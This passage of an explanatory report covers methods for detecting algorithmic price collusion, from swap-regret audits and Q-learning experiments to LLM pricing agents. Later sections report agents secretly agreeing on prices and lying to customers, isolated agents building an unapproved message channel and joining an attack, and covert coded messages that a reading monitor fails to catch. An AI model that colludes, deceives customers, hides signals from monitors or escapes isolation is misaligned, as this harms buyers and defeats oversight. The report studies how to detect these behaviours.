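The audit measures swap regret, which Hartline, Long and Zhang also call calibrated regret. For any two prices p and q, let G(p, q) be the extra profit the seller would have made by charging q in every round in which it actually charged p:

G(p, q) = sum over the rounds at price p of [(q − cost) × sales at q − (p − cost) × sales at p]

swap regret = (1 ÷ number of rounds) × sum over all prices p of the largest G(p, q)

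Suppose a seller charges 10 on 60 of 100 days and earns 100 on each of them. Charging 9 would have earned 112 on each of those days, so G(10, 9) is 60 × 12, or 720. If 9 was the best replacement for 10, and no replacement would have raised profit on the other 40 days, the seller's swap regret is 720/100, or 7.2 a day.

A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Suppose demand was slack on the other 40 days, so the seller charged 7, and it would have earned 20 a day less at 9. Charging 9 every day would have gained 720 on the 60 days when the seller overpriced and lost 800 on the other 40. This measure therefore shows no regret about not charging 9, despite the overpricing.

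Colluding sellers could exploit that gap. In an example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The higher-cost seller charges 0.66. The lower-cost seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, and no single price would have earned more than 0.177, so its best-in-hindsight regret is negative. But it would have earned 0.197 if it had charged 0.52 wherever it charged 0.66.

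Sellers can act on what they know and still pass a swap-regret audit. Hotels near offices, for example, can all charge more in midweek without failing just because their prices rise together. This tolerance is also a weakness, since Xu and colleagues argue that bidders with secretly correlated bids could pass too.

### What the seller has to record

The auditor has to estimate the 112 that a price of 9 would have earned on the days when the seller charged 10, because nobody observed it. To make this estimate possible, the seller must supply the price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among the possible prices for every round. The auditor doesn't need the program's code.

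The probabilities make the estimate possible. Suppose the algorithm had a 5% chance of charging 9 on any given day. If it charged 9 and sold 12 units, the auditor multiplies those sales by 20 to get 240. On all other days, the auditor counts sales at 9 as zero. Since 5% of 240 is 12, the estimate is right on average, but it is far off on any single day, so the auditor needs many days of data.

The 2024 version of the audit worked only if the algorithm had some chance of charging every possible price. A firm could meet this requirement by occasionally charging a random price. With 19 possible prices and a 0.1% minimum chance for each, the algorithm would pick at random in 1.9% of rounds, and its regret would rise by at most 1.9% of the top price.

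*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped the requirement, partly because a shop may have harmless reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For a price that the algorithm had no chance of charging, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it might have charged. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. Demand doesn't rise with price, so these assumptions can't understate the profit the seller passed up.

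These audits can still be harsh. If a seller always charges 10 in a market where the regulator considers prices up to 12, the auditor has to assume that it would have sold just as much at 12. The seller therefore fails even if 10 was the best price it could have charged. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit based on such records could be more lenient and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

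A language model agent that only names a price leaves no record of the probabilities the audit needs. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues asked their agents for probabilities over a range of prices, which would leave something closer to that record. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, an auditor can also estimate the probabilities from how often each price appeared over a period. But Hartline and colleagues leave open how to confirm from the data that the algorithm does change slowly.

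### How long a record, and who has to prove what

The regulator sets a tolerance, r. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin for statistical error is no more than 2r. With a long enough record, a seller whose regret is at most r even under the harsh assumptions passes with a chosen probability, say 95%, and a seller whose regret is 2r or more fails with the same probability. Any other seller could pass or fail. The seller with a regret of 7.2 a day would almost certainly fail if r were 3, but could get either result if r were 5.

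A record is long enough if the number of rounds is at least

2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × top price ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted probability of error, and π is the smallest chance the algorithm gave any possible price. Sales are measured as a share of the customers in a round. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the accepted error is 5%, and r is 5% of the top price. Even if the seller chose among the ten prices with equal probability, so that π is 10%, the formula gives about 80 million rounds, or about 150 years at one price a minute. If π is 2%, it gives 1.7 billion rounds.

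The formula guarantees accuracy even in the worst case, so a shorter record may often be enough. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and see the audit as better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. They list shortening the required record among the open problems.

The seller bears the burden of proof. Missing information counts against it, and so does the error margin, which grows as the record gets shorter. Hartline and colleagues intend the audit as a per se rule, meaning that failing it would be unlawful even without proof of harm. They argue that algorithms with low swap regret already exist and work whatever rivals do, so a firm that wants to maximise profit has no good business reason to use an algorithm that optimises badly.

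That argument would be more persuasive if honest sellers could realistically produce a long enough record. A seller can fail the audit because it colluded, because its software prices badly or is still learning, or because there is too little data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* concedes that a seller whose prices are far from the best response may not be colluding. The audit is therefore not a safe test in Chassang and Ortner's sense. An investigator should look at the estimated regret and the error margin separately. A high estimate with a small margin is evidence that the seller passed up profit, but if the margin is large, the record is inconclusive.

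A pass is also limited, because it applies only to the record, not the program. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and the competitive one runs, the seller should pass. Hartline and colleagues prove that data from one run can't show what the seller would have done had the coin landed the other way.

### When nobody knows the true cost

Regret depends on the seller's cost, which the regulator may know only within a range. The auditor calculates regret for every cost in the range and uses the lowest result, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt. But a colluding seller's prices may look competitive for a firm with higher costs.

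Hartline and colleagues showed this with simple Q-learning programs that kept an estimated value for each price but no record of the rival's last move. Two of them competed for a million rounds in the market described above, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and 19 possible prices. Over 100 repetitions, they mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator that knew the seller's cost would flag the seller, but one that thought the cost could be 0.3 would clear it.

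When a rival charges 0.65, a seller whose cost is about 0.26 makes the most profit by charging 0.60. Nothing in the sales record distinguishes that seller from one whose cost is 0.1 and who is charging too much.

This comparison used only the estimate, without its error margin. The programs tried each price so rarely that the formal rule gives a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence, in a market where no seller could earn even 1 per round. No seller, competitive or not, could have passed the full audit on that record. The simulation still shows that a wide cost range can hide high regret, and a longer record would not fix that.

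Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, and suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the cost each client enters. A log would help with ordinary production costs, but less with the value of keeping a flat free for a later tenant. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, so an honest firm that raises its price when its costs rise could appear to have regret.

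### High prices without threats

Hartline, Long and Zhang's definition applies to one seller at a time, so any seller can comply whatever its rivals do. But this also means a seller can pass while prices in its market stay high.

Part of the problem is too weak a standard. Many learning programs guarantee only low best-in-hindsight regret, and favour whichever price has the best average result so far. A rival can make one price look good for a long time and then change its behaviour. The program will keep charging the old price until that price's average has fallen far enough. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which a rival uses this delay to keep both sellers above their competitive prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than in any competitive outcome, and neither has best-in-hindsight regret in the long run.

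Programs with low swap regret resist this trick. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that they track results separately for the rounds in which they made each choice, so old results don't mislead them after a switch. The paper also shows that a rival facing such a program can't do better in the long run than by committing to a fixed strategy and letting the program respond.

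However, a fixed strategy can keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) study a market in which one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm and a second seller then chooses a pricing policy. They prove that prices are well above the competitive level whenever the second seller's policy earns it at least as much as random pricing would. This holds even if the second seller ignores everything the learner does and so cannot threaten it.

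For example, suppose sellers A and B have no costs, and a customer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper one. Competition would push the price to about 0.

1. B draws a new price at random between 0 and 1 in every round, whatever A does.
2. If A charges p, it wins whenever B's price is higher, which has a probability of 1 − p. A therefore earns p × (1 − p) on average.
3. A's algorithm learns to charge 0.50, which earns the most, 0.25 a round.
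4. B wins when its own price falls below 0.50, and earns 0.125 a round on average. The customer pays 0.375 on average.

A has no regret, because 0.50 is the best response to B's prices. B's swap regret is about 0.375, because with A's price held at 0.50, B could have earned almost 0.50 a round by always charging slightly less. But if B did that, A would learn to undercut it and B would soon earn almost nothing. B's random prices make sense given that A learns, which the audit doesn't take into account.

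Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that a pair of strategies like this can be an equilibrium, in which neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. This holds even when the learner has low swap regret. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to include strategies without explicit threats.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this isn't collusion, because only one seller is behaving competitively. Hartline, Wang and Zhang had already pointed out that their audit would catch the manipulating seller. They add that prices can't stay above the competitive range if both sellers have vanishing swap regret. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), researchers disagree about what the result implies, and much depends on what they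 count as reasonable pricing.

The two sides disagree mainly about the word "collusion". Neither disputes that a pass for one seller is weak evidence about the market as a whole, and this point is more useful to an investigator. In the example, an audit of A alone would find nothing wrong even though customers were paying far more than they would under competition. The audit supports the conclusion that prices are competitive only if every seller passes, and even then only for costs within the range the regulator allowed.

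B's failure wouldn't show what B was trying to do either. In the same reply, Hartline accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates a rival's algorithm from one that doesn't optimise its prices. He concludes that regulation would have to cover both, and that this may be difficult in practice. B's record contains the same random prices in either case, so the investigator would need documents about why B chose its software, or an experiment that changes one seller's prices and records how the other responds.

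## Fourth check: changing a price or a partner and watching the response

Investigators who can run the sellers' systems can create a revealing situation instead of waiting for the market to produce one. The simplest experiment forces a single price change. A second gives the system a new partner, and a third records what the systems would do in every situation they could face. All three work best when the systems' policies are frozen. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market.

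### Forcing a price cut

To look for a reward-punishment scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until two programs had settled, made one of them cut its price for a single round, and then let both choose freely again. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that the other program lowered its price too, and that prices typically returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The program that made the first cut ended up worse off because of the price war, so Calvano and colleagues interpreted the price war as a punishment.

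Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of programs, whose prices averaged 1.775. They forced one seller to cut its price to the level that would earn it the most in that round, about 1.60 against a rival at 1.775. The rival's price then fell by 0.303 on average. In 98.2% of pairs, both sellers later returned to their earlier prices, or to the same repeating cycle of prices. The cut earned an average of 0.035 in its own round and lost 0.208 in later rounds. It was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

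A competitive seller would also respond to a price cut by lowering its own price, so the size of the rival's reduction is more informative than the reduction alone. Under this market's demand formula, the most profitable immediate response to a price of 1.60 was about 1.53. The programs went down to about 1.47, the competitive price, which was a larger cut than competition required.

### Forcing a price rise

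Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price wars follow price rises as well as cuts, which one might not expect if low prices are a threat against undercutting. They also found that programs may settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the first finding in their own pairs. When they forced one seller up to the monopoly price, the other seller's price dropped in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51, and then recovered.

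Their explanation starts from the number of situations the programs can be in. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, there are 225, one for each pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the last round. Two frozen programs always move from a given situation to the same next one, so they must end up repeating one pair of prices or one cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 situations led to the same end point, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance.

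Recovery is also common without any training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the programs' tables with random numbers and found that prices still returned in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained programs. Trained programs recovered faster, in about 5 rounds instead of 14. Similarly, Den Boer and colleagues show that in a simpler market with two possible prices, strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same drop and recovery.

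These results show that the forced cut can't establish punishment, but they don't rule it out. Two sellers could respond to every departure from their usual prices, up or down, with a short price war, and return to high prices from any situation. The threat of a price war would still make undercutting unprofitable. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a punishment rule may react to price rises. To find out whether the threat works, an investigator has to calculate whether some way of undercutting would have been profitable, which requires knowing the rival's response in every situation.

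### Pairing the system with a stranger

A program that has learned a strategy of its own should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by randomly pairing frozen programs from separate training runs 2,000 times. The average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price drop from about 1.78 to 1.53. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop wasn't due to differences in the prices they had settled on in training.

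They report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found the same in a version of the market with 20 prices and attributed it to overfitting, meaning that a program's responses suit the partner it trained with and fail with others. This is plausible, because the programs experiment less as training goes on, so much of each table is based on little or no experience. An unfamiliar partner's prices lead a program to use those parts of its table. If this explanation is right, coordination should weaken when the same amount of training has to cover more situations, and it did. The index dropped from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200.

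In another test, each program faced a scripted seller that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price from then on. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs have no working model of their opponent. However, a frozen program can't learn how a new opponent behaves, so this test adds little to the result with strangers.

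If prices are high only when two systems that have adapted to each other are paired, that is good evidence of coordination. If prices stay high with new partners, the cause is more likely to lie in each system separately, such as a tendency to start with a high price and rarely change it. A test with learning switched off can also understate the prices that new partners would reach if they kept learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched programs with learning switched on, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

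The seemingly simpler check of whether a program uses its rivals' prices at all can miss collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can learn reward-punishment schemes that ignore what the rival does. Such a program punishes its own price cuts by keeping its price low for a while afterward, which removes the profit from cutting. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that programs that could see only their own last price kept colluding even when paired with programs they had not trained with. A program like that could pass both the check on its inputs and a test that looks for collusion to collapse when its partner changes.

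### Whether some other way of undercutting would have paid

Once an investigator knows how a frozen rival responds in every situation, they can work out the profit and the next situation that would follow from each price a seller might charge. A computer can then find the seller's most profitable plan, however many rounds the plan takes. The result can differ from that of the forced cut, because in that test the seller returns to its old rule after one round.

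The two sellers from the earlier example each earn 10 a round when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low price, and a seller that undercuts earns 15. Suppose that a seller charging the high price against a low one earns 2. The rival responds to an undercut by charging the low price for one round, then returns to the high price whatever the other seller does in that round.

- If the seller undercuts once and immediately goes back to the high price, it earns 15 + 2 = 17 over two rounds, less than the 20 it would have earned by never undercutting.
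- If it also charges the low price while the rival does, it earns 15 + 6 = 21, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

The forced cut would show only the first plan and make the threat look effective.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already doing as well as they could against their partner, and this was true of both programs in only one pair. Because the main experiment trained the programs for a fixed number of rounds, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their choices were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had. The best plan still raised profit by 10.4%. This suggests that prices stay high because the programs never try the deviations that would be more profitable.

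### Genuine or spurious collusion

This result bears on a years-old dispute over whether collusion between such programs is genuine or spurious. *Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion is genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Collusion* that their programs genuinely collude. They say their programs explore at random, whereas those studied by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes explore mechanically. They maintain that when exploration is random, programs that learn only from the prices they charge acquire genuinely collusive strategies. As evidence, they cite the forced price cut and also that the outcome depends on patience. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's simulations show the same dependence, with an average profit index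 of 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 and 0.65 at 0.95. Threats of future punishment would produce this pattern, but poor learning might too, because a program that gives more weight to future profit has more to estimate.

Some support comes from a simpler market, where the programs' strategies are easier to interpret. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that Q-learning programs learn to punish departures from the going price, and that the most successful ones learn "win-stay lose-shift", repeating a choice that worked and changing one that didn't.

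Den Boer and colleagues, however, find that programs that choose between two prices don't systematically learn collusive strategies, and that many of their high prices come from strategies that aren't collusive equilibria. Lambin attributes the high prices to the programs learning at the same time and considers the apparent punishments spurious.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could gain by deviating from its settled behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that calculation as covering a single change of price followed by a return to the old rule, while theirs allows a seller to keep deviating. Both results can therefore be correct, and the programs' price wars deter a simple undercut but not a well-planned one.

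How much this matters depends on who might undercut. The best plan is a demanding standard, because a seller would have to know how its rival would respond to every price, and few real firms know that. A threat that deters simple price cuts could keep prices high for a long time among sellers that consider nothing more complex. But the audit does give reason to doubt that a price war shows a working punishment scheme, at least for this algorithm in this market. An investigator who wants to show collusion in Harrington's sense should therefore test price rises as well as cuts, and look for profitable plans that last longer than one round.

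### A map of every response

Calculating the best plan requires data on costs and demand, which an investigator may not have. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a check that needs neither. The investigator records the price each frozen policy would set in every situation and draws the results as a strategy graph. Each situation is a point, called a state, with one arrow to the state that would follow it.

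They explain the idea with two sellers that can each charge one of three prices: the competitive price, the monopoly price or the midpoint between them. Each state is the pair of prices charged in the last round, so there are nine states. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to the state where both sellers charge the competitive price, and prices stay there.

In one collusive equilibrium, both sellers settle on the monopoly price. Only two states lead directly there, the state where both already charge it and the state where both charge the competitive price. The other seven lead to the competitive price first, so if either seller departs from the monopoly price, both charge the competitive price for a round before returning to the monopoly price.

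| | Competitive example | Collusive example |
|---|---|---|
| Return paths through the busiest transit state | 1 | 8 |
| Arrows into the state where prices settle | 9 | 2 |
| Rounds needed to return after a deviation | 1 | 2 |

A return path is the route from a state to where prices settle, and the count in the first row includes the transit state's own path. Under competition, each state lies only on its own path, while under collusion the punishment state lies on all eight. The investigator can count paths and arrows without knowing which prices the states represent.

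Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs to see whether real learning produces the same patterns. The programs chose among 15 prices and had discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The profit index had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of return paths through the busiest transit state, −0.67 with the number of arrows into the settled state, and 0.57 with the average length of a return path. Among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 and a profit index above 0.8, the busiest transit state typically lay on 223 of a possible 224 return paths.

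A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no threshold that would work across markets. Their results also show how the check could produce false flags. In 500 pairs of programs that hadn't trained together, the average index was only 0.14, but the busiest transit state still lay on an average of 89 return paths, and the number of paths was almost unrelated to the index. A bottleneck may therefore be left over from earlier training with a different partner.

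A bottleneck also does not show that a threat works. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs came from nearly the same market and learned in nearly the same way, and most of them could have gained by undercutting. Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their method only as a screen.

The method also misses collusion sustained by permanent punishment. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price, but would charge the competitive price forever after any deviation. No path leads back to the monopoly price, so that state is disconnected from the rest of the graph, where every state leads to the competitive price. The measures use only the largest connected part of the graph, which looks perfectly competitive. Of the 28 equilibria in the three-price game that the method classes as competitive, 27 contain a collusive state that it misses for this reason. The trained programs hardly ever had such a state.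 An investigator who can match the states to actual prices could avoid the problem by checking which state the market is in.

The number of questions can become too large to ask them all. It equals the number of prices raised to the power of the product of the number of sellers and the number of rounds they remember. Two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one round require 225 questions, but four such sellers require 50,625. The investigator also has to confirm that the policy being tested is the one the firm uses in the market.

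### What carries over to language models

The pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* saw up to 100 past rounds. Even if they could choose among only 15 prices, two sellers with that memory would have 15 to the power of 200 possible histories, a number with 236 digits. The same history can also lead to different prices, because a language model's output is partly random. Researchers therefore cannot map every history to a price or calculate the best deviation exactly.

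Investigators can force a price change or replace a partner if they can restore the agent's prompt, market history and notes to an earlier point. They would have to repeat each test many times, with and without the change, to separate its effect from random variation.

The collapse with strangers doesn't carry over to language models, which can reach high prices without having trained together, as Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers did. Two other substitutions would probably be more useful. Bringing in a partner that runs on an unrelated model would help show whether high prices depend on a shared model, and bringing in a scripted seller that keeps undercutting would help show whether they survive without the rival's cooperation.

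Evidence of punishment is weaker among language models than among Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. Under P1, the prompt that led to higher prices, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with the agent cutting its own price by about 0.01 in the next round. Under P2, the agent's cut was about 0.002. They consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under P1.

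But in this market, a seller that maximized its profit in each round, expecting its rival to repeat its last price, would respond to a cut of 0.10 with a cut of about 0.04. The agents responded less than that, so their behavior can be explained without a threat. The rerun with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* also reversed the earlier difference between the prompts. Agents responded about twice as strongly to their rival under P2 as under P1, although P1 again led to higher prices.

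Fish and colleagues tested more directly whether agents hold back because they expect a price war. They rewound runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased the insights the agent had noted. They did this for each agent in rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, with each of three sentences, for a total of 3,024 trials. In another 4,032 trials, they instead inserted one of four sentences about undercutting the competitor. These lowered the price by 0.038 on average, almost exactly as much as the sentences about price wars had raised it.

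The second set of trials matters because erasing an agent's insights might affect its price whatever the new sentence says. Both sets erased the insights, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the new sentences must have made a difference.

The effects also varied with the prompt, and each kind of sentence changed prices more when the prompt pushed them the other way. The sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 with P2 but by only 0.020 with P1. The sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.050 with P1 and by 0.025 with P2. Fish and colleagues infer that P1 already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when their notes don't mention one.

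This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasoning may not be what determines its choices. But it covers only the first 13 of 300 rounds, when prices had not necessarily settled, so it doesn't show how much concern about price wars helps keep prices high later. An investigator could test this by rewinding to later rounds, but only if the firm had saved the agent's notes and still had access to the same version of the model.

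## Fifth check: agreements and signals in messages between agents

If the systems can write to one another, an investigator who obtains their messages may find one agent explicitly proposing to fix prices and another accepting. But agents can also agree on a price and then not charge it, or hide signals in messages that look harmless. So the investigator has to compare what the agents write with what they do.

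### Sellers that can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of giving sellers a message channel while keeping everything else the same. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In a double auction, both sides name prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price. Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers in ten sessions, and had no message channel in another ten. The prompt did not suggest using the channel to collude.

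Sellers that could message each other kept asking for more than $90, and their asking prices became more alike as the session went on. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. Another language model read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and found more attempts to coordinate when the sellers could message each other.

Whether the sellers gained anything is less clear. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but total profit was lower with messages, at about $451 against $613. The 95% intervals overlap for both measures. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers traded roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and 79 without. They apparently held out for prices that buyers refused to pay. Collusion has to benefit those taking part, so this looks more like attempted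 collusion than successful collusion.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, nobody would have a reason to change their offer at any single price between $80 and $100. The difference between the two sets of sessions is therefore better evidence than whether prices were above $90.

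Agrawal and colleagues also added an AI overseer that read the sellers' messages, and warned the sellers that they could lose their licences for colluding. The average trade price fell to $86.24. But when the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their margins were too thin, the price was $96.16, almost the same as with that threat alone ($96.26). Monitoring may therefore do little to deter agents under strong pressure to make a profit.

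Agents have also proposed common prices in more open-ended simulations. In Vending-Bench, by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to the blog post *From Bankruptcy to Cartel Leader*, Claude Opus 4.6 secretly agreed with rival AI agents to keep prices high and earned a record $8,017. This account is secondhand. The post says the model also lied to customers, so the profit doesn't show how much the agreements were worth.

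Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists collusion among the problems its researchers found in groups of Claude agents. In the pricing games, the agents coordinated around minimum prices even without direct communication, according to The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026). Closing a message channel may therefore not end coordination. The agents all came from one developer, so they may have settled on similar minimum prices because their models reason alike.

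### A channel that nobody had provided

An investigator also has to check whether systems that are supposed to be isolated can contact each other. In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills, and none of them should have been able to contact the others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the incident in August 2026. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

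Rose and colleagues describe how the agents created their channels by exploiting a flaw in a package manager, a tool for installing software. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in the weeks before the attack, the agents had jointly searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's test systems and shared what they found.

One company ran all these agents, so this was not coordination between separately run systems. Rival firms' agents would usually have different goals and share less infrastructure. But the incident shows that agents can use ordinary shared software to communicate, so an investigator should list everything that two systems can both write to, including tools not intended for messages. Access to a channel doesn't prove participation, since about 500 of the agents did not join the attack. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes more broadly that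 safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to a group.

### Messages that look innocent

Two agents that share a secret convention can exchange messages that read like ordinary remarks. If the messages look statistically the same with and without the hidden signal, no monitor that only reads them can do better than chance. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, therefore tests how the recipient reacts. A partner that knows the convention should respond to the exact wording, while an outsider should respond only to the meaning. The test works as follows:

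1. Take a recorded prompt in which the suspected partner received a message.
2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Give the original and the reworded version to a fresh copy of the partner several times each, and record how often it lowers, holds or raises its price or withdraws its offer.
4. Do the same with an outsider. This is another copy of the same model in the partner's position, with the public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
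5. Subtract the change in the outsider's behaviour from the change in the partner's.

Suppose the partner holds its price in 80% of replies to the original message and 30% of replies to the reworded one, and lowers it in the rest. Its behaviour has changed by 0.50. If the outsider holds its price in 60% of replies to the original and 55% of replies to the reworded version, its behaviour has changed by 0.05. The score is the difference between the two changes, 0.45. Denamganaï also subtracts the change that random variation alone would produce.

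He tried the test in a smaller version of Agrawal and colleagues' auction, with three sellers and three buyers running on a DeepSeek model. One seller's messages came from a script. In some markets, a second seller had private instructions that linked a feature of the wording to a pricing decision. He ran ten markets in each of five conditions and replayed 40 rounds per condition. In the fifth condition, the script combined the code with an openly stated intention, which sometimes agreed with the code and sometimes contradicted it. The table lists these two cases separately.

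| Condition | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared reward and covert code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code with a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

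The test clearly separated markets with a code from those without one, even where the stated intention contradicted the code and the partner followed the code in only 57% of rounds.

Denamganaï compared the test with a monitor, a language model that read the messages and judged whether the market contained collusion. When the monitor saw only the scripted seller's messages, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it saw every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where no seller had instructions to collude, but only six of the ten with the covert code alone.

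He counts the nine as false alarms, but some may not have been. The monitor flagged these markets because the sellers were openly discussing minimum prices, and Agrawal and colleagues had found that sellers with a message channel try to coordinate without being told to. An experiment that labels markets by the sellers' instructions can't show whether such a flag is wrong.

### What the rewording test cannot see

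A high score shows that the partner is using a private channel, but this is not necessarily collusion, since two firms' agents might have developed a harmless shorthand. The test also misses collusion that works through shared incentives while the messages stay neutral, as the second row of the table shows. Signals carried by the choice of what to say go undetected too, because rewording preserves the meaning.

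The test could also miss hidden signals between firms whose agents run on the same base model. The outsider runs on the same model as the partner, so if the convention comes from the model itself and not from private instructions, the outsider will share it and the score will shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs on another developer's model.

The experiment was also an easy case. The code was in the partner's instructions, and the partner's notes mentioned it in all 40 of the replayed rounds from the markets with only the code. An investigator with those records could have found the code by reading them. The test would be more useful where the notes are too long or obscure to interpret, but Denamganaï didn't try it on a code that agents had developed themselves, or on agents that expected to be tested.

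The main practical advantage of this check is that it may need only one firm's records. The partner's prompts contain the messages it received, so an investigator doesn't need the sender's system. The investigator does need access to the same version of the partner's model, and has to check that it still behaves as it did. In Denamganaï's replays, the most common reply to an unchanged prompt matched the original action 84% of the time in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones.

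### What agents say and what they do

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared agents' conversations with their actions in teams that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in each team a private channel and had a language model rate the conversation for collusion from 0 to 5.

To measure actions, Nakamura and colleagues calculated each agent's regret, the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. They then subtracted the pair's average regret from the other agents' average. If the pair could have gained 0.1 on average and the others 0.3, the pair's advantage is 0.2. The comparison can give three kinds of positive result:

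- Direct collusion appears in both the conversation and the actions.
- Hidden collusion appears only in the actions.
- Attempted collusion, which they also call "collusion on paper", appears only in the conversation.

The study tested 19 models and compared each pair with a team that had no private channel. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 models, and the conversation rating rose by at least one point in 15. Without that instruction, the advantage still rose in 11 models, but the rating rose by at least one point in only two.

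Nakamura and colleagues read the second result as a sign of hidden collusion. However, the count alone is weak evidence, because even if the private channel had no effect, the advantage would rise in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of giving two agents more room to communicate.

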